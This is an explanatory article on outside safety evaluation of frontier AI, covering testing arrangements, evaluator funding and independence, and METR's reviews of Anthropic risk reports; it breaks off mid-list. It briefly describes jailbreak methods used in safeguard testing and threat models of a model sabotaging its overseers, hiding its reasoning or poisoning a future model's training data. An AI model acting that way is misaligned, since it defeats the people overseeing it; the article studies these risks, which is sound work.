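# Industry-commissioned and public-interest evaluation of frontier AI safety

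## Who tests frontier AI, and for whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Developers, the companies that build these models, make safety claims, which are statements that a model, a safeguard or a working practice keeps a named risk below some level. For instance, a developer might claim that its newest model gives a novice no serious help towards building a biological weapon. Developers do much of the testing behind such claims themselves, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders, including nonprofits, security firms, government institutes and academics, do the rest. Their findings often reach the public through the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its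 tests and safeguards.

Industry-commissioned evaluation is outside testing that a developer requests and pays for. Public-interest evaluation is assessment whose questions and reporting obligations serve the public, whoever funds it. Public-interest evaluators usually have less access to the model, and much of the debate about outside testing concerns this tradeoff between access and independence.

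### What an evaluation involves

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Other evaluations assess the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

A capability test measures what a model can do. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio is a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the test among the outside tests for GPT-5. Because a model that refuses to answer can look much like one that doesn't know the answer, OpenAI let testers in biology and cybersecurity try versions with and without the safety measures. A high score still needs interpreting. The Frontier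 Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

In a safeguard test, the tester plays the attacker to see whether a model's protections hold. The tester might reword a forbidden request, spread it over a long conversation that weakens the model's refusals, or write a chemical compound in an unusual notation. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits them with concrete improvements. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, but a failed attack proves much less because the result depends on the attacker's skill. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes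 that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release.

The third kind of work may involve no new tests. Developers sometimes publish a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk their systems pose. Anthropic wrote one about sabotage, the danger that a model might work against the people who use or oversee it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the report. A reviewer checks the reasoning that leads from the test results to the conclusion. One common error is to treat a failure to find evidence of danger as evidence that there is no danger. The method's weakness is that a reviewer who only reads about safeguards cannot see whether they work as described.

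### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest definitions. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers both evaluation and verification. An audit systematically checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and an audit of a frontier developer draws on non-public evidence.

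Suppose a developer reports a low score on a virology test. An outsider who puts her own virology questions to the model is evaluating it. If she re-runs the developer's test to check the reported score, she is verifying a claim. An auditor would go further, and might read internal records and interview staff to find out whether the company followed its own safety policy when it judged the score acceptable.

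Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025, although they count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would carry out such audits, so some caution is warranted about its case for a larger auditing industry, but this doesn't undermine its definitions.

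### Who counts as a third party

A second set of labels describes the tester's relation to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the developer the first party, its contractors second parties, and outsiders third parties. It treats third-party assessments as trustworthy because the testers have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Under these definitions, a security firm that tests a model for a fee is a second party.

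OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum would call the same firm a third party. The Forum's account of third-party assessment also allows some open-ended testing by a developer's own staff, provided they are sufficiently independent of the internal team that ran the original tests. Taken strictly, the Californian definition would leave very few third parties among the people who see a model before its release. OpenAI, for example, requires its outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, so even an assessor who refuses payment has a contract with the company.

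So the phrase "third-party tested" tells a reader little. It helps more to ask who holds each of four roles:

- who asks for the work
- who pays for it
- who grants access to the model and to other evidence
- who decides what the public gets to read

One company can hold all four roles. OpenAI invites assessors, offers all of them compensation, supplies the model, and reviews and approves what they publish from the work. But the roles are easily split. Some of OpenAI's assessors decline the money, so OpenAI does not pay for their work but still holds the other three roles. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information could appear, while METR wrote the public text.

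### Five arrangements

Sorting outside tests by these roles gives five common arrangements. Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5's hacking abilities for OpenAI, is the likeliest example of a tester that a developer commissions and pays. The payment is inferred from Irregular being a commercial firm, because OpenAI doesn't say which assessors decline payment. METR is the standard example of an evaluator that developers invite but do not pay. UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

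Testing under a legal duty is newer. The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how developers must give the Commission access and how it selects independent experts.

In the last arrangement, anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results without an invitation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, does something similar, though it rates companies rather than testing models. It also sends the companies questionnaires. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among its outside testers.

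| Arrangement | Who asks | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioned and paid | Developer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator writes, developer approves | Irregular |
| Invited but unpaid | Developer or evaluator | Evaluator's own funders | Developer | Evaluator writes, developer clears non-public details | METR |
| Government testing under voluntary agreement | Institute and developer | Taxpayers | Developer, by choice | Institute, within the agreement | UK AISI |
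| Testing under a legal duty | Public authority | Public authority | Developer, under compulsion | Public authority, within confidentiality rules | European Commission |
| Uninvited | Tester | Tester's own funders | Nobody: the tester uses what the public can use | Tester | Future of Life Institute (rates companies) |

The access column varies least. In four of the five rows the developer grants access, and it can refuse unless it has a legal duty to do so. Uninvited testers don't depend on the developer for access, but they see only the public product, and the developer still has some power over them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing the account or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise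 of legal protection for independent evaluation done in good faith.

### Why developers want outside tests

The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons for outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by repeating a test, examining its design or reviewing the argument based on it. Repeating a test is most useful near a decision point, such as when a model scores just below the level at which the company's policy would require stronger safeguards. Robustness means having outsiders use their own methods to see whether they reach the same conclusion. Supplementation means bringing in outside expertise or staff. Few AI companies employ enough biosecurity specialists, and some questions about weapons involve classified knowledge that no company has.

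The Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. A virologist who helps a developer write a better virology test has done valuable work, but she has not evaluated the developer's safety claims. The outside experts thanked in a system card may have evaluated such claims or helped with the developer's own testing.

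Developers also seek outside evaluation because they want to be believed. OpenAI says outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation" and builds trust in its own tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic instead lets evaluators see the material and publish their own reasoned conclusions. Credibility also has commercial value. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to reassure business customers and insurers, and to give a company evidence in court that it took reasonable care.

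Brundage and colleagues report that testing by UK AISI and CAISI before release found safety problems that developers then addressed. OpenAI gives a more detailed example of outside review from gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI was concerned that a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, and did that retraining itself to estimate the worst case. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so the company shared its methods and results with external reviewers over several weeks and asked for recommendations. Their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which lets readers see some of what the reviewers changed.

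### Why the public wants them

People outside the companies want independent testing because they don't want to rely on the developer's word. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, complained in a talk that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to a blog summary by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy.

The complaint applies even to developers acting in good faith. A developer decides how much testing is enough while competing to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. The people who would bear the harm have no part in that decision and little means of inspecting it. Governments also have a practical interest in third-party evaluation. In the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced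 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

Bommasani and colleagues also argue that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any developer employs or hires. Because these people come from more places and professions than a developer's staff, they are likely to notice things that a small expert team would miss. This is an argument for broad, uninvited testing rather than for audits, which rely on a few specialists with deep access. The two approaches are compatible, but neither replaces the other.

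Developers and the public both benefit when a tester finds a fault before release. But if the finding is embarrassing or the fault is expensive to fix, the public would want to know about it, while the developer may prefer to fix it quietly or ask testers a narrower question next time.

### A range, with METR in the middle

Evaluations range from commissioned to public-interest, and much of the important work on unreleased models falls between the two. The same evaluator can be independent in one role but not in another.

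METR is the clearest case of an evaluator with both public-interest and industry ties. It takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It chooses its own methods and writes its own reports, which places it near the public-interest end. But it needs the companies' consent for access, and they also decided which of their secrets could appear in its Frontier Risk Report. Its ties to them have since grown closer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and in November OpenAI signed up METR as one of four embedded assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

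## How evaluators are paid, and whether payment changes findings

The main forms of support for evaluators of frontier AI are fees from the developers they assess, free use of those developers' models, donations, and venture capital. Many organisations combine several of these.

### Where the money comes from

The most prominent fee arrangement is between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator in September 2026. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access close to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to expose flaws and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such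 work over five years. This forecast covers spending by both companies, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's contributions directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources" (CNBC, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that it is odd for a company to pay its evaluator while saying that someone else should.

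Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company practices. The testers choose their own methods, but Google DeepMind's staff rate the severity of the results and write the reports. Google DeepMind doesn't name the testers, so readers can't look up what other business they have with Google. xAI, which develops the Grok models, said in a survey response that it had commissioned outside tests, but it didn't name the testers either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally requests a fair market price for its work.

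Developers give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they meter and bill the use of their models. METR calls the quantity significant and uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said that several developers provide free access even when it isn't evaluating anything for them.

METR pays its staff mainly from donations, which are growing quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (*Updates*). CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authorities for 2024. The comparison may exaggerate the growth, because donors often spread a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work from a collaborative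 funding initiative. This is more than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so part of it was probably counted in other years.

METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives public money from UK AISI and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

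Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, has a more mixed income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, alongside paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

Venture capital is the newest source of funding for evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. CNBC reported that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors presumably expect growth, and model developers are among the obvious customers.

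### How the hope of repeat work can bias an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 on each assessment and hopes to do ten more for the same developer, for a further $2 million in profit. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the expected cost of writing it is $600,000, three times the profit on the current job. The evaluator therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody at the developer asks for it. This pressure exists wherever one client supplies a large share of an evaluator's expected income. A contract that forbids tying payment to findings doesn't remove it, because a mild report still makes the next contract more likely.

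Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on big AI companies for revenue would have an incentive to start "rubber-stamping stuff". Freedman has a stake in the argument, since Fathom promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators and helped draft language for a bill that would create one.

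An evaluator can give way to this pressure without lying. Safety testing involves many judgement calls where a lenient answer is defensible. Evaluators have to decide how many hours to spend looking for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, whether an ambiguous sentence in a model's reasoning counts as evidence of deception, and whether to write "we found no sign of danger" or "our tests could easily have missed it". An evaluator who hopes to work with the client again may settle most of these questions in the client's favour and sincerely believe each answer.

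Selection can make findings more lenient even if no evaluator changes its standards. If a developer tries ten honest evaluators, some stricter than others, and invites back the five it found easiest to work with, then after a few rounds the remaining evaluators will be more lenient than the original ten. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that experts see Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers as a threat to independence. This concern applies equally to paid and unpaid evaluators.

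An evaluator with more clients would depend less on any one of them. The Accenture agreement is non-exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. But there are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator known for being severe with one may find the others wary. Reuters also reported talks about preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. If developers applied such a rule to whole evaluation firms and not just to individuals, each firm would depend on one client for this work.

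METR risks its access more than its income, because its donors would go on paying its salaries if a developer shut it out.

### Business partners, shareholders and former colleagues

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic began before the evaluation work. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A report that Claude was unsafe could damage Accenture's business of helping companies and governments deploy AI, which may matter more to Accenture than the evaluation fee.

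More than 100 researchers and practitioners objected to ties of this kind in an open letter published on 18 September 2026, the day of the Accenture announcement. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs it
- it has no other significant commercial business with such companies
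- it accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings

The signatories don't object to fees themselves, but they want to ban payment that depends on the result. They also want funding arrangements that assure evaluators their money will continue after an unflattering report. This matters because an evaluator on a fixed fee, which the ban allows, may still hope for repeat work. The ban covers any "reward", so it would presumably also apply to free tokens that a developer gave only to evaluators it liked.

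In October Anthropic published its own criteria, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic as a client without serious harm, so it may well count as financially independent under these criteria. It is less likely to meet the letter's condition, which rules out evaluators that have a significant business relationship with the company, even if they could survive without it. Whether Accenture meets that condition depends largely on what counts as "significant", which the letter doesn't define.

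Some signatories have interests of their own. They include people from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Vals AI, who all signed in a personal capacity. A rule against other commercial business would favour specialist evaluators over large consultancies. Other signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics with no obvious stake in who wins the contracts.

Equity creates a more direct conflict, because an unfavorable report could reduce the value of the evaluator's shares. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, arguing that gains from these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for a research group, but it also gives Epoch AI a small financial interest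 in the success of the industry it measures.

People move between evaluators and developers too. METR says it competes with AI companies for staff, and that the companies' rising pay limits its recruitment. An evaluator's employee may therefore be assessing a future employer. Tomek Korbak, then at UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Both later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. They believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI told CNBC that it had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Without knowing what they shared, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Their careers show how small the field is. The overlap has benefits, since people who have worked inside a developer know where to look for problems.

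METR's critics are mostly concerned with its social and financial ties. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR is tied to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He is the fund's main financial backer, and its recommendations have brought METR donations.

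METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In its earlier appeal, it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it has failed to remove. METR's summary of the ban mentions employees but not investors, so the ban wouldn't satisfy critics like Sacks.

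Embedding evaluators at AI companies will bring the two sides closer. Six METR employees now have hardware and office space at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. People who share an office for months often become friends, and conflict-of-interest forms are poorly suited to detecting this.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

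None of these ties proves that any particular finding was wrong. The best evidence that how auditors are paid can change their findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, whose report goes to the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system. They described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. They chose 233 of the factories at random for the new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

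1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory lost its choice.
2. The auditor's pay came from a central pool instead of from the factory.
3. The researchers set a fixed fee in advance, so auditors could not compete for work by cutting their prices and their effort.
4. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

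The researchers also took independent readings at factories under the old rules, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the independent readings put the share at 59%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms also reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

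The factories responded by polluting less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary from one reading to another). This was a modest change, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked, because factories were assigned to the new rules at random. It is much weaker evidence about any single part, and it can't show how much of the effect came from payment. If auditors became honest mainly because they expected someone to repeat their measurements, central payment without re-checks might achieve little. Re-checks might also fail if factories could still replace strict auditors.

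### Industry money in drug research

Medicine has much more evidence, though it is less clear about causes. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The review appeared through Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and drew on 75 papers that together had examined thousands of studies.

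Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a treatment, that ratio would imply about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones. The ratio was slightly higher for the studies' overall conclusions, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), and sponsored studies' conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. The evidence on side effects was too thin to show whether sponsorship made a difference. The estimate was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

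Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored studies were similar to the others on most standard measures of quality, and somewhat better at blinding, the practice of hiding from patients or researchers who receives which treatment. If sponsorship does bias research, the bias must come from something these measures don't cover. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival or a poorly chosen dose, or leave an unwelcome study unpublished, and each study it did publish could still be technically sound.

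The main objection is that nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Manufacturers may pay for studies of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, so part of the gap may reflect better drugs. This could explain why sponsored studies report positive results more often, but it is a less convincing explanation for conclusions that go beyond the results.

The drug evidence suggests that readers of AI evaluations may miss the effect of payment if they check only whether a test was done competently, because the developer may already have influenced the result by choosing what to test.

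### FrontierMath

The best-known AI dispute over evaluator funding concerns FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%.

Epoch AI revealed only at that point that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. In January 2025, after a complaint on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI's associate director Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models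 on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping back a separate set to check results independently.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model and measured a score of about 10%.

Someone who knew only the funding arrangement and the two scores might conclude that OpenAI had cheated. There are several innocent explanations, some of which Epoch AI offered itself:

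- **A different model.** The released o3 was not the version OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI said it had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use.
- **More computing power.** OpenAI may have let the model work for longer on each problem, or given it better supporting software. Its December results also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch AI later measured.
- **Different problems.** Epoch AI used a newer and larger version of the problem set.

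No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, so the gap between the scores is weak evidence about whether OpenAI cheated. It is even weaker evidence about whether payment biased Epoch AI, which published a score less than half as high as the one OpenAI had announced, even though OpenAI had paid it.

The damage came from the terms of the funding. They gave OpenAI access to the test and, for a while, kept Epoch AI from disclosing who had paid for it. During that time, readers couldn't properly judge the result of a benchmark that appeared independent. Epoch AI could make the later measurement because it had kept the ability to run its own test and publish the result.

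Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and before accepting a project it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It still works for OpenAI. Its list of paid projects for 2026 includes an audit of the FrontierMath data and a tool for verifying answers to open mathematical problems.

FrontierMath is also an imperfect guide to safety testing, because a developer wants a high score in mathematics but would usually prefer a low one in a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon. Bias toward low scores is harder to detect, because a low score may only mean that the tester didn't try very hard, while a high score requires the model to produce correct answers that others can check.

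### What carries over to AI

The incentives in Gujarat resemble those in commissioned AI testing, because in both cases the organisation being examined picks the examiner and can decline to hire it again. The table compares the four changes in the trial with the situation in frontier AI in autumn 2026.

| Change in the Gujarat trial | Position in frontier AI |
| --- | --- |
| Random assignment of auditors | Developers choose their evaluators |
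| Payment from a central pool | Anthropic pays Accenture directly; METR relies mainly on donations |
| Fixed fee, set in advance | Apollo Research rejects fees that depend on results, but negotiates its price with clients |
| Independent re-checks, later with rewards for accuracy | Re-checks are rare, because a second team would need the same access |

Under METR's model, developers pay no fee but still choose their evaluator. This adopts part of the trial's second change without the first or the fourth. No one has tested whether that part is enough.

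The comparison is weakest on measurement. A second team with the right instrument can check how much particulate matter a chimney emits. AI evaluators can similarly repeat some tests, such as a set of virology questions with known answers, but they have no instrument for measuring the probability that a model would sabotage its developer's work. Two careful reviewers can disagree about that probability without either being biased, and nobody can pay a bonus for accuracy without knowing the correct answer.

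Duflo and colleagues could also compare hundreds of factories, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and few other organisations have comparable skills. Choosing evaluators at random from such a small pool might send a biology specialist to examine a model's hacking abilities. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters, which probably explains why honest reports led to cleaner factories. An honest report on an AI model will have less effect where no authority can act on it.

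No comparable experiment on AI evaluators is known. Comparing the published reports of paid and unpaid evaluators wouldn't show whether payment changes findings, because the two groups examine different models with different access. Researchers could feasibly run a small experiment by giving many evaluators the same test records and telling a random subset that the developer was considering them for further work. If that subset rated the risk lower than the others did, that would be direct evidence of the bias critics fear.

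### The case for paid evaluators

Defenders of paid evaluation argue that reputation keeps evaluators honest. Clients pay an evaluator for its credibility, so it could lose all of them at once if a report turned out to have hidden a danger. Apollo Research wants evaluation to be modelled on larger, established industries, where payment for outside checks is normal. Its safeguards include refusing work that would misrepresent its results and refusing grants or investments, though not evaluation contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

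Reputation constrains evaluators only if someone can tell a good report from a lenient one. The auditors in Gujarat had reputations too, and a factory that wanted convenient readings had reason to prefer an auditor known for supplying them. Frontier AI has a more attentive audience. The FrontierMath complaint became public within weeks of the disclosure, and Epoch AI had to respond. But outsiders could repeat at least part of that test once OpenAI released the model. They are far less likely to catch a lenient judgement about internal safeguards they never see.

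Another argument for fees is practical. METR told potential donors that its fundraising limited its recruitment, and that recruitment was the main constraint on doing more and better work. If evaluators can't charge, charities must pay for checks on some of the best-funded companies in the world. Fees let testing grow with the industry that makes it necessary. This is a good reason for developers to bear the cost, but they could do so without choosing the evaluator or paying it directly. Developers already contribute, alongside philanthropies, to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million whose grantees include SecureBio, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

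### Donors and governments have aims too

Many of METR's supporters give money because they fear that humanity could lose control of AI, a danger METR's mission statement describes. An evaluator with such donors might gain from alarming results, since alarm attracts donations, but METR has also published reassuring ones. Its 2025 report on GPT-5, for example, concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the threats it had examined. Donors can still influence an organisation without changing its conclusions, because they decide which risks get studied. A group funded to study loss of control may never look at discrimination or fraud.

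Governments have mixed motives as well. A state that hopes to attract AI companies may not welcome a report that delays a product, and its security agencies may prefer to keep a newly discovered weakness to themselves. Public funding also leaves an institute exposed to a change of government. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for sustained capability testing outside the developers. They list their employer, the research organisation RAND, among the bodies that already do some of this work, so RAND could benefit from the recommendation.

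These biases differ from the developer's. A donor who worries about catastrophe rarely loses money when a particular model turns out to be safe, while a developer can lose a great deal when a test delays a release. The pressures also tend to push in different directions. If an evaluator that depends on the developer's fees and one that depends on worried donors reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two evaluators with the same funder, but only if both were answering the same question.

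## What evaluators are asked to find out

Two honest evaluators with the same access to a model can reach very different findings if they ask different questions. Developers usually commission evaluations to inform a release decision. They want to know which faults they can fix before launch, and whether the model crosses a threshold in their safety framework, the policy in which a company promises stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Public-interest evaluators are more likely to ask whether a company's claims are true, how companies compare, or whom a product harms once people use it.

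| Question | Who acts on the answer | What a reassuring answer leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model cross a threshold in the developer's framework? | The developer, before release | Risks that the framework doesn't cover |
| Which faults can the developer fix before launch? | The developer's engineers | Faults that the testers didn't look for |
| Is the developer's claim true? | Anyone who relies on the claim | Everything outside the claim |
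| How do companies compare? | Customers and lawmakers | Whether even the best company is safe enough |
| Whom does the product harm in use? | Regulators and the organisations that use it | What the same model could do elsewhere |

A further question is whether anyone should build or sell the system at all. A release test can't inform the decision to build, because the developer has already built the model. Tests can show how likely a harm is, but not whether the benefits justify it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should supply evidence and leave that judgment to regulators, courts and other decision-makers. The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in its title are bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

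### A survey that could hardly give a worrying answer

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on the wording of a question. The company wanted to know whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating research, which could make AI or other dangerous technologies advance much faster. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

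METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked just as reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting staff write in any number.

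The framing may also have influenced the answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Even so, three people at first answered that the model would probably reach the threshold within three months, and two that it already could. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify what they meant. Four then changed their answers to "unlikely", and the fifth never answered the question directly, though Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

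METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But if a company asks only its worried staff to reconsider, the result can only become more reassuring.

METR also thought that Anthropic had set the wrong threshold. AI could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research, for example if it ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

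METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence to rely on.

### Reviewing an argument that the developer wrote

The reviewer of a risk report starts from someone else's argument. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic defined the threat as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, and chose which model to analyse. A reviewer can challenge the reasoning within those limits and object to the limits themselves, but doesn't set them.

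METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk of sabotage. The first case, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, listed nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a future model. It rested on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

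In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two, but it raised three significant objections:

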